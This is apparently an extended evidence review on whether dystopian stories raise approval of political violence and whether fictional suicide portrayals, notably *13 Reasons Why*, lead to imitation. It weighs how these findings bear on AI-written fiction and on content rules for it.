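In each experiment, one group read about 1,700 words from the start of *The Hunger Games* and watched nearly 18 minutes of clips from the films. The heroine, Katniss, lives in a starving district whose rulers force children to kill each other on television. The text stops just before officials draw the children's names. In the clips, Katniss takes her sister's place, sees other children die and joins a rebellion. People inspired by her bomb a government dam. In the first experiment, another group read and watched a similar amount of *Divergent*, in which the government sorts 16-year-olds into factions and later controls some of them through implants. The heroine violently stops an official who is about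 to use mind control for a mass killing. A control group in each experiment answered the questions without reading or watching anything first.

Participants then used a slider from 0 ("Never justifiable") to 100 ("Always justifiable") to judge five kinds of action "if a government is perceived as unjust". The average scores for the two violent ones were:

| Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
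|---|---|---|
| First experiment: *Hunger Games* v. no media | 20 v. 12 | 22 v. 13 |
| First experiment: *Divergent* v. no media | 18 v. 12 | 24 v. 13 |
| Second experiment: *Hunger Games* v. no media | 31 v. 24 | 31 v. 22 |
| Third experiment: *Hunger Games* v. no media | 30 v. 25 (not significant) | 29 v. 24 (not significant) |
| Third experiment: *Hunger Games* v. news of real protests | 30 v. 23 | 29 v. 23 (not significant) |

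In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Jones and Paris describe the rise in the first experiment as "about eight percentage points". This refers to the average position of the slider, not the share of people who support violence. It could mean that everyone moved by eight points or that one person in ten moved by 80. Even after the rise, the average answer was much closer to "never" than to "always".

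The effect was mostly limited to destructive acts. When Jones and Paris pooled the three experiments, approval of property damage rose from 28 to 34 and of cyber-attacks from 30 to 34. Approval of civil disobedience barely changed, at 74 without the story and 73 with it. Judging by the standard errors, approval of violent protest rose by very roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12. This is near the top of the plausible range for the short-term effect of violent games on aggression.

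Few participants seem to have been trying to please the researchers. When Jones and Paris asked what the study was for, only 2 of 973 people guessed one of the hypotheses, and another 52 came fairly close. But two choices in the analysis make the results look a little stronger than they are. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which check only for a rise and halve the p-value when there is one. They also left out anyone who skipped any of the five questions. Almost nobody did in the first experiment, but about a fifth of the people in the *Hunger Games* and no-media groups did in the other two. If the slider started at "never", some of them may have left it there because that was their answer. Neither choice fully accounts for the finding, because the pooled results for violence would still be significant in an ordinary two-tailed test, and the first experiment has hardly any missing answers.

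### Whether violence or injustice made the difference

Since dystopian films contain plenty of fighting, the second experiment included a group who watched scenes from the *Fast and Furious* action films. This group was not significantly more approving of political violence than the no-media group. Jones and Paris conclude that violent images alone do not have this effect, which is consistent with the weak results of experiments on violent games and aggression.

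The material shown to the *Hunger Games* and action groups differed in more than its politics. In an essay reposted by The Critical Flame as *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, Jones and Paris describe the action scenes as similar in length and type to the violence in the *Hunger Games* excerpts. The lengths are similar, at about six and seven minutes. But the *Hunger Games* group also watched another 11 minutes of film and read a chapter's worth of prose, while the action group read nothing. People die in the *Hunger Games* clips, including a little girl, whereas the *Fast and Furious* clips show only crashes and fistfights with injuries. The action group also found its clips much less interesting (0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.54). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few minutes of car crashes don't make people approve of rebellion, but weaker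 evidence that the political theme caused the effect. An equally gripping and bloody story without a tyrant, such as a war film or a murder mystery, would have been a better test.

In the third experiment, one group read news reports about the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014 and watched 17 minutes of news footage showing tear gas, gunfire and injured people. This group approved of violence about as much as the no-media group did. Jones and Paris suggest that fictional narratives can be more powerful than real events.

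The two accounts also differ in how clear the injustice is. In *The Hunger Games*, it is obvious who is in the wrong. In the articles about Thailand, by contrast, participants read that the government had won a democratic election and had the support of the rural poor, and that its opponents were strongest among the urban elite and middle class. A reader could easily conclude that these protesters had no right to use force. The result may therefore mean only that people approve of rebellion more after hearing about clear injustice than after hearing about a complicated dispute. A fairer test of fiction against fact would use a real government that almost everyone considers monstrous.

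### Later studies of political fiction

No direct replication of these experiments, successful or failed, seems to have appeared. Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* list for the paper includes citing works up to 2025. None has a title that identifies it as a replication, although a replication could have a less obvious title. The evidence for the central finding therefore comes from one pair of researchers, and their third experiment did not clearly repeat the difference from the no-media group.

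*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* comes closest to an independent check. Its meta-analysis combined these experiments with three other sets and found that a single exposure to supposedly radicalising media increased support for political violence by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.19. This is about a third of the effect of *The Hunger Games* and may be zero. But the meta-analysis included the action clips and the Thai news, which Jones and Paris had not found to have an effect, along with violent political messages, positive or negative news stories about political events and an Islamic State propaganda video. The estimate is a reason to doubt that a single exposure to political media generally radicalises people, but it has little bearing on dystopian novels. The review found no sign that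 any of the experimenters had fixed their analysis plans in advance.

Vezzali, McKeown and colleagues (2020), in *May the odds be ever in your favor*, tested much longer exposure to the same story. In Italy, 50 secondary-school pupils read the *Hunger Games* trilogy over six months and discussed its injustices with researchers once a month. Another 39 pupils, who already knew the books or films, had no sessions. Afterwards the two groups were about equally willing to sign petitions or demonstrate on behalf of immigrants (attending the sessions had a correlation of 0.06 with willingness). Among pupils who favoured hierarchy between social groups, the sessions were indirectly linked to willingness through anger at inequality. In a survey of 162 British and American adults, Vezzali and colleagues found the indirect link only among people who opposed hierarchy. They suggest that guided discussion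 reached pupils who would otherwise have missed the message. That is possible, but opposite patterns in two small samples could easily be due to chance. The study measured peaceful action, so it does not contradict Jones and Paris, but it suggests that even months with the trilogy don't reliably make readers more willing to take political action.

Studies of other political fiction have found mixed results. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) report the clearest null result in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*. They showed people an episode of *The X-Files* about a secret elite plotting world domination, with mass surveillance and murdered witnesses. In two studies with a total of 244 people, viewers were no more likely than non-viewers to believe that governments do such things. Nera and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for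 the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for gay marriage.

These results can be reconciled if stories affect what people approve of more than what they think is true. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had an immediate advantage of 0.17 standard deviations on attitudes but only 0.02 on beliefs. Viewers of *The X-Files* can easily dismiss the plot as made up, but an invented case may be as useful as a real one for thinking about a moral question, such as whether rebellion against a cruel government would be right.

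### From a stated opinion to a harm

Even if a dystopian story does raise approval of violent protest by several points, nobody knows whether the effect lasts a week, because Jones and Paris measured it in the same session and did not follow participants up. People who already knew *The Hunger Games* approved of violence more than people who did not, but they may have chosen the story because it suited their views. Jones and Paris also asked about petitions, volunteering, contacting a representative and posting political comments, and the story made no significant difference to people's intentions to do these. They did not ask whether anyone would take part in violence. They think it highly unlikely that fiction alone would send people into the streets to break things, since unrest depends on grievances, resources and opportunity.

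The larger problem is that the change may not be for the worse. The question was about a government that people perceive as unjust, and hardly anyone thinks armed resistance to such a government is always wrong. A participant who moves the slider from 0 to 20 after reading about the televised murder of children may have remembered the resistance to the Nazis. Unlike pushing a child off a tricycle, holding this opinion harms nobody, and many people would consider it more sensible than the view that rebellion is never justified.

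The best reply is that people can be wrong when they perceive a government as unjust, as when they storm a parliament because they believe a false story about a stolen election. If fiction makes everyone slightly readier to accept violence against governments they consider tyrannical, it also emboldens those who are mistaken. This is a reasonable worry in a country where many people hold such beliefs. But the effect would have to last, carry over from an imaginary regime to a real one, and change what people do, and Jones and Paris tested none of these steps.

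### Tyranny as a forbidden theme

Limiting graphic detail would do little to reduce this effect. The *Hunger Games* prose in the experiments contains almost no violence, while the action clips were almost entirely violent and had no clear effect. If a model left the wounds out of the novelist's torture scene, the story could still convince readers that the secret policeman's government deserves to fall. To prevent that, a company would have to restrict stories in which a government is cruel and people are right to fight it.

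Such a rule would cover some of the most admired political fiction. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* fits Jones and Paris's definition of totalitarian dystopia, though they did not test it, and it may have a different effect because its rebel is crushed. A company could exempt it by banning only stories in which the uprising succeeds, but then it would allow stories about tyranny only if the tyrant wins. The rule would also suit real tyrants. According to a *New York Times* report that Jones and Paris cite, the Thai authorities detained protesters in 2014 after they used the salute from *The Hunger Games*.

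It is plausible that these stories do civic good, but the evidence for that isn't strong either. Orwell gave people words for abuses of power, and The Conversation's *Could The Hunger Games turn your teen into a revolutionary?* points out that "Big Brother" and "Thought Police" are now part of everyday speech. Jones and Paris found no loss of trust in politicians, although critics often fear that dark political stories breed cynicism. They also found slightly higher support for open debate among people who had seen *The Hunger Games* (81 against 77 on a 100-point scale), but this was one of many comparisons and was based on only two questions, whose answers did not agree closely. Wimmer (2026) cites studies in which fiction increased empathy and reduced prejudice. Vezzali and colleagues describe one in which Italian children read and discussed passages about prejudice from *Harry Potter*.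 Those who identified with Harry then had better attitudes towards immigrant children than a group who had read other passages.

If this evidence is right, propaganda in story form also deserves to be taken seriously, because the absorption that helps readers sympathise with Harry could also help them sympathise with a terrorist. The standard example is *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel in which white supremacists overthrow the American government. The radicalisation review reports that researchers have implicated it and similar books in the radicalisation of several terrorists, including in the case of the Oklahoma City bombing. It also mentions the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery describing an invented Jewish plot for world domination, which is still sold alongside extremist tracts. But the *Protocols* did its damage by passing for a real document, so a rule against forgery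 would cover it better than a rule about fiction.

These cases have the same weakness as lists of mass shooters who played violent games, because nobody knows how many people read *The Turner Diaries* and committed no violence. The review's broader figures for online extremist material are more worrying. Involvement in political violence correlated at 0.23 with coming across such material and at 0.28 with seeking it out. But the review rates this evidence as low quality, and the material was mostly magazines, videos and forums rather than novels. People who already sympathise with a violent group are also more likely to look for its videos. The correlations are better evidence for restricting a group's recruitment material than for restricting novels.

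*The Turner Diaries* and *The Hunger Games* have much the same plot, in which brave rebels take up arms against a government that the story presents as monstrous. To ban one and allow the other based on theme, a company would have to decide which oppression is real on behalf of users of every political persuasion. Readers disagree about this even for a single book. In *Capital or the Capitol?*, Hill describes how the rival right-wing and left-wing populisms that backed Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders in the 2016 American election converged in responses to *The Hunger Games*.

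The two books differ in whether their targets are real. Katniss fights an imaginary Capitol, while *The Turner Diaries* celebrates the murder of Jews and Black people. A company can act on that difference without deciding when rebellion is justified, by refusing stories that urge violence against real groups or serve as recruitment material for real movements. OpenAI's rule on extremist content already does this in part. Under such a rule, the novelist could still give the prisoner a speech calling for the regime's overthrow, provided that the regime is invented and the speech isn't a manifesto for a real group with the names changed.

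## Stories about suicide and the evidence for imitation

Unlike research on aggression and political attitudes, research on suicide concerns deaths, so premise 2, that the harm is worth preventing, is easy to accept even if the effect is small. Premise 1, that stories about suicide lead some readers or viewers to imitate them, is harder to accept.

Researchers use the term "Werther effect" for suicides that imitate one in a news report or work of fiction. The name comes from *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, Goethe's 1774 novel about a young man who kills himself after a rejection in love. People blamed the book for suicides among young men, and some countries banned it. Modern researchers count deaths in official records before and after a story appears. They have studied news much more than fiction.

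### News reports

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, pooled studies of news about real suicides. It uses the rate ratio, which is the number of deaths after a report divided by the number expected without it. A ratio of 1.13 means 13% more deaths than expected.

"Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide", a 2020 meta-analysis in the BMJ, estimated that suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after news of a celebrity's suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by the same method rose by 30%. Each additional article about suicide in general made no detectable difference, although the studies behind this result typically looked only at the following day.

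Some of the deaths seem to have been additional, because the total would not have risen if people who were already about to die had merely copied the celebrity's method. The news may also have hastened some deaths that would have happened later anyway, but follow-ups of two months or less were too short to show this. The 13% estimate may be too high, because the funnel plot suggests that some studies with null results are missing. The studies of deaths by the same method showed no such sign.

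The increase was larger after the suicides of entertainers (17%) than of other celebrities (8%). *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, adds that the suicides of famous villains and business leaders do not seem to prompt imitation. This suggests that people imitate someone they admire or identify with. A much-loved fictional character might have a similar influence, but a celebrity's death is real and fills the news for days, so the 13% increase can't simply be applied to a novel.

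### The thinner evidence on fiction

Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, included only twelve studies, six on deaths and six on attempts. They graded each study's risk of bias, mainly by how well the study accounted for other causes such as long-term trends. No study was graded better than "moderate risk", and only two of the studies on deaths reached that grade. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series released in 2017 in which a 17-year-old girl, Hannah Baker, kills herself and leaves recordings that blame people around her.

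| What researchers compared | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news: all suicides | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
| Celebrity news: suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| Fiction: suicides, moderate-risk studies | 2 | 1.18 | 1.09 to 1.27 |
| Fiction: suicides, all studies | 6 | 1.18 | 1.00 to 1.40 |
| Fiction: attempts, moderate-risk studies | 2 | 1.33 | 0.84 to 2.09 |
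| Fiction: attempts, all studies | 6 | 1.25 | 1.07 to 1.47 |

The ratio of 1.18 comes from a single programme, so it is less solid than the evidence on news, although the two look equally strong. One of the two studies used American deaths and the other used deaths in Ontario. Anything else that raised suicides among young North Americans in the spring of 2017 could have affected both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Two researchers who worked on the meta-analysis had also led these two studies, and one of them helped to grade the risk of bias. The older studies have serious flaws, so the grades may well be right, but an outside grader would have been more convincing. The funnel plots also suggested that publication bias was likely among the studies of deaths.

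The older programmes varied widely. They included a BBC series about a suicide prevention charity and American soap operas in which most of the suicidal characters survived. Only one of the four weaker studies of deaths found an increase, which followed a German series about a student's suicide.

A 1996 episode of the British hospital drama *Casualty* provides more direct evidence. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reports that hospital visits for the kind of self-harm it showed rose by 17% in the following week, and that 20% of patients said the programme had influenced their decision. In most studies in this field, researchers cannot tell whether the people who harmed themselves had seen the programme.

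An earlier meta-analysis, Ferguson's *13 Reasons Why Not* (2019), reached the opposite conclusion, that the data did not support the idea that fiction spreads suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it combined small experiments with studies of whole populations, and deaths with symptoms of depression. They add that it left out several key studies and did not systematically assess the quality of the rest.

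The objection about mixed outcomes is strong, because suicide is so rare that an experiment with a few hundred people could not detect a change in it, and a viewer's mood after a film is a poor substitute. But the objections show only that Ferguson's null result is weak evidence of safety. The case for harm still depends on research about *13 Reasons Why*. In *Media portrayals and public health implications for suicide and other behaviors*, VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen describe the evidence on media portrayals as mixed.

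### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. The last one showed Hannah's death in graphic detail because the series' creators believed an honest depiction would deter viewers from suicide. Suicide prevention groups objected to the scene and to the series' suggestions that asking for help is futile and that a suicide can teach other people a lesson. Netflix cut the scene in July 2019.

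Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, examined American death records from 2013 to 2017. After allowing for season and an existing upward trend, they found that suicides among people aged 10 to 17 were 28.9% higher in April 2017 than expected. They found no significant change among adults. Homicides did not change either, which is evidence against a general rise in violent death.

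The researchers had predicted that girls would be affected most, since the main character is a girl, but the rise was significant only among boys. It was 35% among boys (interval 12% to 64%) and 15% among girls (interval −11% to 50%). If the true effect were the same for both sexes, a gap this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time. The data therefore don't show that the series affected only boys, and the failed prediction is less damaging than it looks.

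A bigger problem is that suicides were already above the forecast in March, when viewers could watch the series only on the last day of the month. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) used the same data and again found the April rise among boys, but it was no larger than the one in March. Romer also did not find an increase over the three months after the release.

Romer's other objection concerns the trend in suicides among American males aged 15 to 19, which rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. He thought this rise was too large for one television series to explain. A straight-line forecast will be too low if the rise is accelerating. Suppose a country has 100, 102, 106 and 112 youth suicides in four successive years. A straight line predicts 115 for the fifth year. If the rise keeps accelerating at the same pace, the real figure will be 120, and a researcher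 who relies on the line will count five deaths as extra even though they follow the existing trend.

This objection applies most clearly to Bridge's best-known figure, an estimated 195 extra deaths between April and December 2017. Only 58 of them fell in April. The other 137 were spread over the next eight months, about 17 a month, and a forecast that was slightly too low all year would produce the same pattern.

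The published confidence interval for the 195 extra deaths, 168 to 222, is also too narrow. It results from treating the 195 as a direct count, but that figure is the difference between about 1,346 recorded deaths and a forecast. Chance variation in the recorded deaths alone would widen the interval to roughly 123 to 267, and uncertainty about the forecast would widen it further.

Romer's method also has a weakness, because he fitted a curved trend to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series caused deaths in those months, the deaths would have bent the curve upwards, and removing the trend would have removed part of the effect.

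Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that both of their methods had allowed for the trend and that Romer had ignored seasonal variation. They pointed out that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. They stressed that Romer had reproduced their April result.

In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), Romer answered that nobody would expect a trailer to do as much harm as the series itself. He cited evidence that Twitter discussion of the series increased sharply in April and that Google searches about suicide did not rise noticeably until early April. He also repeated that the forecasting method assumed a straight-line trend.

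Romer's argument about March is more convincing. If trailers caused the March rise, they must have been about as harmful as 13 hours of television that included a graphic death, even though the public was not yet paying much attention. Something else more likely raised suicides in March, and it may have continued into April. The series could still have had an additional effect.

Romer later examined weekly deaths from 2013 to 2018 and found that adolescent suicides rise in spring and drop during the summer holidays, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*. Once he allowed for this pattern and other factors, the apparent effect of the series disappeared.

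*Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality* confirms that the seasons matter, reporting that visits by young Americans were 15% higher in April than in January and 37% lower in July. But Bridge's team had already adjusted for the seasons, and a rise that recurs every spring cannot by itself explain why April 2017 had the highest rate in five years. Romer had also written in 2020 that he could see no seasonal cycles in the monthly data. Weekly data may have revealed cycles that were hidden in the monthly data, but his change of explanation is a reason for some caution. The dispute continued in 2024, when Niederkrotenthaler and four colleagues responded in a *Letter to the Editor*.

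Other evidence is just as mixed. Guinovart and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of the series, five of which examined deaths. Three of those five found a rise among adolescents, and the other two, both by Romer, did not. Niederkrotenthaler's American study found a larger percentage rise among girls than boys, although it used the same national records as Bridge's team, with a slightly wider age range.

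Studies of children's hospitals consistently found more visits for suicidal behaviour after the release. Yet conversations with a crisis text service fell by 12.7% over 18 days, which could mean that fewer young people were in crisis or that fewer asked for help. *Demographic Risk Factors for Suicide among Youths in The Netherlands* reports no rise in youth suicides there in March or April 2017, but this is weak evidence because a small country has few in any month.

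The rise in the spring of 2017 was real, but its cause is uncertain. The series could plausibly have had a small effect, particularly given the evidence on news, and even a small effect would matter. Before the release, about 116 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month, so an 18% increase would mean about 21 more deaths a month. A company can reasonably take precautions against such a risk without proof, as long as they place little burden on writers.

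More recent work has not added much on fiction. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on imitation of violence, calls suicide the best-established imitation effect, but bases this mostly on news studies.

### Stories of recovery

Stories may also protect people from suicide. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself but stops when three boys remind him of another way to deal with his troubles.

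In *Is the narrative the message?* (2022), Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues studied 6,367 newspaper and online articles about suicide that appeared in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. They classed 2,882 as potentially harmful because they described either a celebrity's suicide or another person's suicide and its method. They classed another 355 as protective because they offered hope, help or alternatives without describing any suicidal act. Suicides tended to rise in the four weeks after potentially harmful articles and fall in the four weeks after protective ones.

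The result is encouraging, but the large number of articles makes it look more secure than it is. About 30 articles appeared each week, and the researchers treated each one as a separate event, so they counted the same deaths many times. The protective articles also became much more common during the study, rising from 54 in 2011 to 130 in 2014, so anything else that changed over those years could have affected the comparison.

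There is less evidence on fiction. Bridge and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had tested whether fictional stories of coping reduce suicidal behaviour. The closest example may be a song that the rapper Logic named after the phone number of an American crisis line. Hawley's team describe a study in which calls to the line increased greatly and suicides fell when people were discussing the song most.

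Surveys of people who watched *13 Reasons Why* suggest that the same story can help some viewers and harm others. Guinovart and colleagues describe a survey of 21,062 young people who had seen the whole first season. Among those with a history of suicidal thoughts, 59% said the thoughts had become less frequent or severe, and 16.5% said they had become more so. But this survey left out everyone who had stopped watching. In a smaller study of 87 young people who came to a psychiatric emergency department, about half had seen the series, and 51% of those believed it had increased their risk of suicide. Ferguson surveyed 174 young people and found no link between fiction about suicide and suicidal thoughts.

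Romer and colleagues surveyed young adults before and after the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. Those who finished it were at lower risk afterwards than those who had not watched, while those who stopped partway were at higher risk. Perhaps the ending helped, but people who were already feeling worse may also have been more likely to stop. Three of the studies that reported benefits came from a research group with indirect funding from Netflix, which is another reason not to rely on them too heavily.

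### What the guidelines advise

The World Health Organization and the US National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines for fiction in 2019. Such guidelines generally advise writers to leave out the method, avoid presenting suicide as inevitable or as a solution, show characters who cope, and tell audiences where to find help. *Media Exposure of Suicidal Behaviour* (Sufrate-Sorzano, Di Nitto and colleagues, 2023) examined six systematic reviews of this kind of advice. Five of the reviews supported messages of hope or recovery, four supported leaving out the method and place, and three supported avoiding romantic or glorified portrayals.

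A count of reviews does not measure how well each piece of advice works, and the direct evidence is uneven:

| Advice | Evidence from news | Evidence from fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Fairly strong: deaths by the same method rose by 30% after celebrity reports that gave it | Weak: deaths by the method shown in *13 Reasons Why* did not clearly rise |
| Avoid making suicide seem inevitable or romantic | Moderate: more suicides followed Toronto articles that called suicide inevitable | Indirect: the series ignored similar advice, but nobody has isolated the effect |
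| Show someone coping | Moderate: suicides fell after such articles in Toronto | Almost none on suicidal behaviour |
| Say where to find help | Some support in three of the six reviews | Limited: calls to a crisis line rose after Logic's song |

The advice against detailing suicide methods has the best support, and it doesn't depend entirely on imitation. Such details can also be used as instructions, and a model can leave them out with little loss to writers.

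*Suicide in the media*, an older review of 55 studies of news, gives some support to the advice about tone. It found that studies of stories with a negative view of suicide were 99% less likely to report imitation. The creators of *13 Reasons Why* hoped that an unappealing portrayal would deter viewers, and this finding partly supports them. But a writer can make a death seem terrible by describing the grief it causes, without showing how it happened.

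The advice to include hope is harder to turn into a rule. It makes sense for a television drama aimed at teenagers, but requiring every tragedy to include a recovery and a helpline number would be absurd. Some serious novels are about people nobody saved, and a cheerful ending would make those novels false. The evidence that hopeful fiction prevents suicides is too weak to justify imposing such an ending on an adult writer.

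Suppose the novelist's prisoner kills himself in his cell. A model can write the chapter without explaining how he did it, and focus on his last conversation, the guards' indifference and his sister's grief. If the plot makes his death look like successful revenge on everyone who failed him, the model could suggest a less flattering portrayal and then write what the novelist chooses. It could be more insistent with a teenager, since the worrying findings about fiction mostly concern adolescents. If the user seems to be in danger, the model should follow the company's rules on self-harm over any rule about fiction. *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* describes a rating scale that a company could adapt to test how its models handle such scenes.

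This evidence does not require a ban on suicide as a subject. The best-supported risks come from particular portrayals, and the mere mention of suicide in the news has no clear effect on deaths. A ban would also prevent the model from writing about someone who considers suicide and decides to live, the kind of story most likely to help.

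## Whether findings on films and games apply to AI-written fiction

Most of the evidence so far comes from films, games, television and news reports, which other people made and are much the same for everyone. The novelist's torture scene would be text written on request, adjusted to one person's taste and continued for as long as that person liked. Premise 3, that the findings carry over to text written by or with an AI model, is therefore an assumption, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. Researchers published several studies in 2025 and 2026 of people who write or role-play fiction with AI models, but none of those described below measured whether violent fiction changed how participants treated other people afterwards. The next best approach is to consider separately whether each difference from older media should make the effect larger or smaller.

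### Text instead of images

A written scene might affect people less than a film because they don't see blood or hear screams, and squeamish readers can skim. It might also affect them more, because they have to picture the wounds themselves. The General Aggression Model gives no reason to think text is an exception. Very few experiments have tested the effects of reading violent scenes.

Brad Bushman and four colleagues published the largest experiments on written violence in *When God Sanctions Killing* (2007). Students read a passage adapted from the Book of Judges, in which a mob rapes a woman, her husband cuts up her body and the tribes of Israel go to war over the crime. The researchers told half the students that the passage came from the Bible and the other half that it came from an ancient scroll. Half of each group also read an extra sentence in which God commands the war. Everyone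 then took the noise-blast test. According to *Christians and Torture* (2009), a teacher's blog post about the study, aggression was measured by how often a student chose the two loudest settings.

*Backbiting and bloodshed in books* (Coyne, Ridge and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments that used a short story about a student's quarrel with her roommate. In one version, they slap, scratch and throw things. In the other, the student secretly films the roommate breaking dormitory rules and threatens to post the video online. According to Pacific Standard's *Reading Fiction Impacts Aggressive Behavior*, a fictitious partner pestered the participants while they read, with messages such as "You're wasting my time!" One experiment then measured physical aggression with noise blasts. The other used a computer ball game in which participants could leave the partner out.

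| Experiment | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scripture, Brigham Young University | 248, of whom 99% believed in God and the Bible | More aggression if the passage was supposedly biblical or if God commanded the war |
| Scripture, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | 242, of whom 50% believed in God and 27% in the Bible | More aggression if God commanded the war, especially among believers |
| Roommates, noise blasts | 67 | Louder and longer blasts after the fight than after the threat |
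| Roommates, ball game | 90 | Fewer throws to the partner after the threat than after the fight |

The sample sizes for the scripture experiments come from another blog post, *Study Finds that Scripture Inspires Aggression in Students* (2007).

None of the four experiments included a group who read something peaceful, so they cannot show that violent text makes readers more aggressive. Suppose that people who read about friendly roommates would choose an average noise level of 5. If readers of the fight also chose 5 and readers of the threat chose 4, the researchers would find a difference even though the fight had no effect. Pacific Standard also points out that Coyne's study does not show that reading about aggression makes people more aggressive.

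The experiments also share the weaknesses of other laboratory studies. They measured mild acts a few minutes after reading, and counting only the loudest blasts is one of many ways to score the test. In Coyne's experiments, the students had just been insulted. One of those experiments had about 34 people in each group and the other about 45, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting differences of about 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, respectively. Defenders of the research on violent games now estimate the effect of a short session at about 0.3, which is smaller than these experiments could reliably detect.

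Still, the results suggest that the effect of a violent text depends partly on whether a moral authority approves of the violence and how easily readers can imitate it. Bushman's students all read about the same rape and dismemberment, and the groups differed only in where the passage supposedly came from and whether God approved of the revenge. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When God Sanctions Killing, the People Listen*, God's approval had some effect even on non-believers. Leaving the wounds out of the torture scene would not remove such an effect, but few readers will regard a fictional secret policeman as a moral authority. In Coyne's study, people tended to retaliate in the way they had just read about, which is easier after a story about a quarrel between roommates than after one about a torture chamber.

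In a doctoral thesis, *Is the Pen Mightier than the Sword?*, Pigden (2021) compared reading violence with watching it. The first of three experiments found no effects. In the second, both reading and watching violence made people less helpful than a control group, but the readers scored higher on social cognition, the ability to understand other people. In the third, reading violent fiction increased aggression, but the effect depended on how aggressive and empathetic the reader already was. Because the results were mixed, the one finding of increased aggression needs replication.

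*Read anything mean lately?*, a survey of 223 adolescents by Stockdale, Coyne and colleagues, found that those who read more aggression in books behaved more aggressively, even after statistical controls. Aggressive teenagers may prefer such books, as the catalyst model would predict. Pigden found that people who preferred reading fiction were less aggressive and more empathetic, but people with those traits may be more drawn to fiction. These studies give no good reason to expect a written torture scene to affect people more than a filmed one, but they are too few to show that it affects them less.

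### A user who requests and shapes the story

A user who asks a model for a torture scene decides who suffers and can ask for a crueller draft. If people learn aggression by rehearsing it, this control might strengthen the effect. But a novelist revising a scene is also thinking about pace and dialogue, which might create some distance from the violence. The closest evidence comes from studies comparing playing a violent game with watching one.

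In *Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching* (2008), Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken randomly assigned Dutch children aged 10 to 13 to spend 15 minutes playing the fighting game *Tekken 3*, watching another child play it on a separate screen, or playing the non-violent *Crash Bandicoot 2*. Their classmates later reported who had hit, teased or gossiped about others during playtime. The researchers counted only acts that classmates considered deliberately hostile, which makes this a much more realistic measure than noise blasts.

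Boys who had played the violent game were more aggressive than boys who had watched it. Polman and colleagues conclude that violent games affect boys more than violent television does. But boys who had played the violent game were not significantly more aggressive than boys who had played the non-violent one, so playing itself could explain the result. The violent game's players were also more frustrated than the non-violent game's players. The experiment found no effect among girls. With only 8 boys playing *Tekken*, 10 watching it and 10 playing *Crash Bandicoot*, it could detect only very large differences, and about a third of the children had guessed its purpose.

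Two studies of male students suggest that interactivity may strengthen the effects of violent media. In *Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?*, 102 men played a game, watched a recording of play or watched a film. Later researchers cite it as evidence that violent games have stronger effects than passive media. *Identification Matters*, an experiment with 169 men, suggests that interactive violence affects players' aggressive feelings by making them identify with the character. If so, a user who plays a torturer may be affected more than a novelist who writes about one. But the second study's result concerns feelings, which are easier to change than behaviour.

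Weber, Behr and colleagues (2020), in *Video game violence and interactivity*, built a shooting game to vary violence and interactivity separately. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect as large as a chosen minimum. This is more informative than failing to find a difference. Using minimums based on well-known meta-analyses, they found equivalent aggression after violent and non-violent play. However, violence increased aggression when the player's skill matched the game's level of interactivity and reduced it when they did not match. If that pattern is real, interactivity does not simply strengthen the effect of violence.

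One study of emotion recognition is less relevant than it first appears. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* (Ubaradka and Khanganba, 2025) compared 27 Indian students who played violent games for at least two hours a day with 27 who watched violent films and programmes for at least as long but did not play games. The students saw a series of faces and had to press a key whenever a particular emotion appeared. Under the General Aggression Model, habitual exposure to violence should make people worse at recognising happy faces, and the researchers expected a larger effect among players.

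| Measure | Game players | Film and television viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key presses when the emotion appeared | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Mistaken key presses when it did not | 12.1% | 9.9% |
| Time to respond correctly | 585 ms | 600 ms |

Only the difference in correct presses was significant. Both groups recognised happy faces best. Ubaradka and Khanganba suggest that games may train attention. But the players also pressed the key slightly more often when they should not have, so they may have made more correct presses partly because they were more willing to press. A standard measure of how well people tell two things apart, called d′, accounts for both rates. Calculated from the group averages, it is about 2.2 for players and 2.1 for viewers, a small difference.

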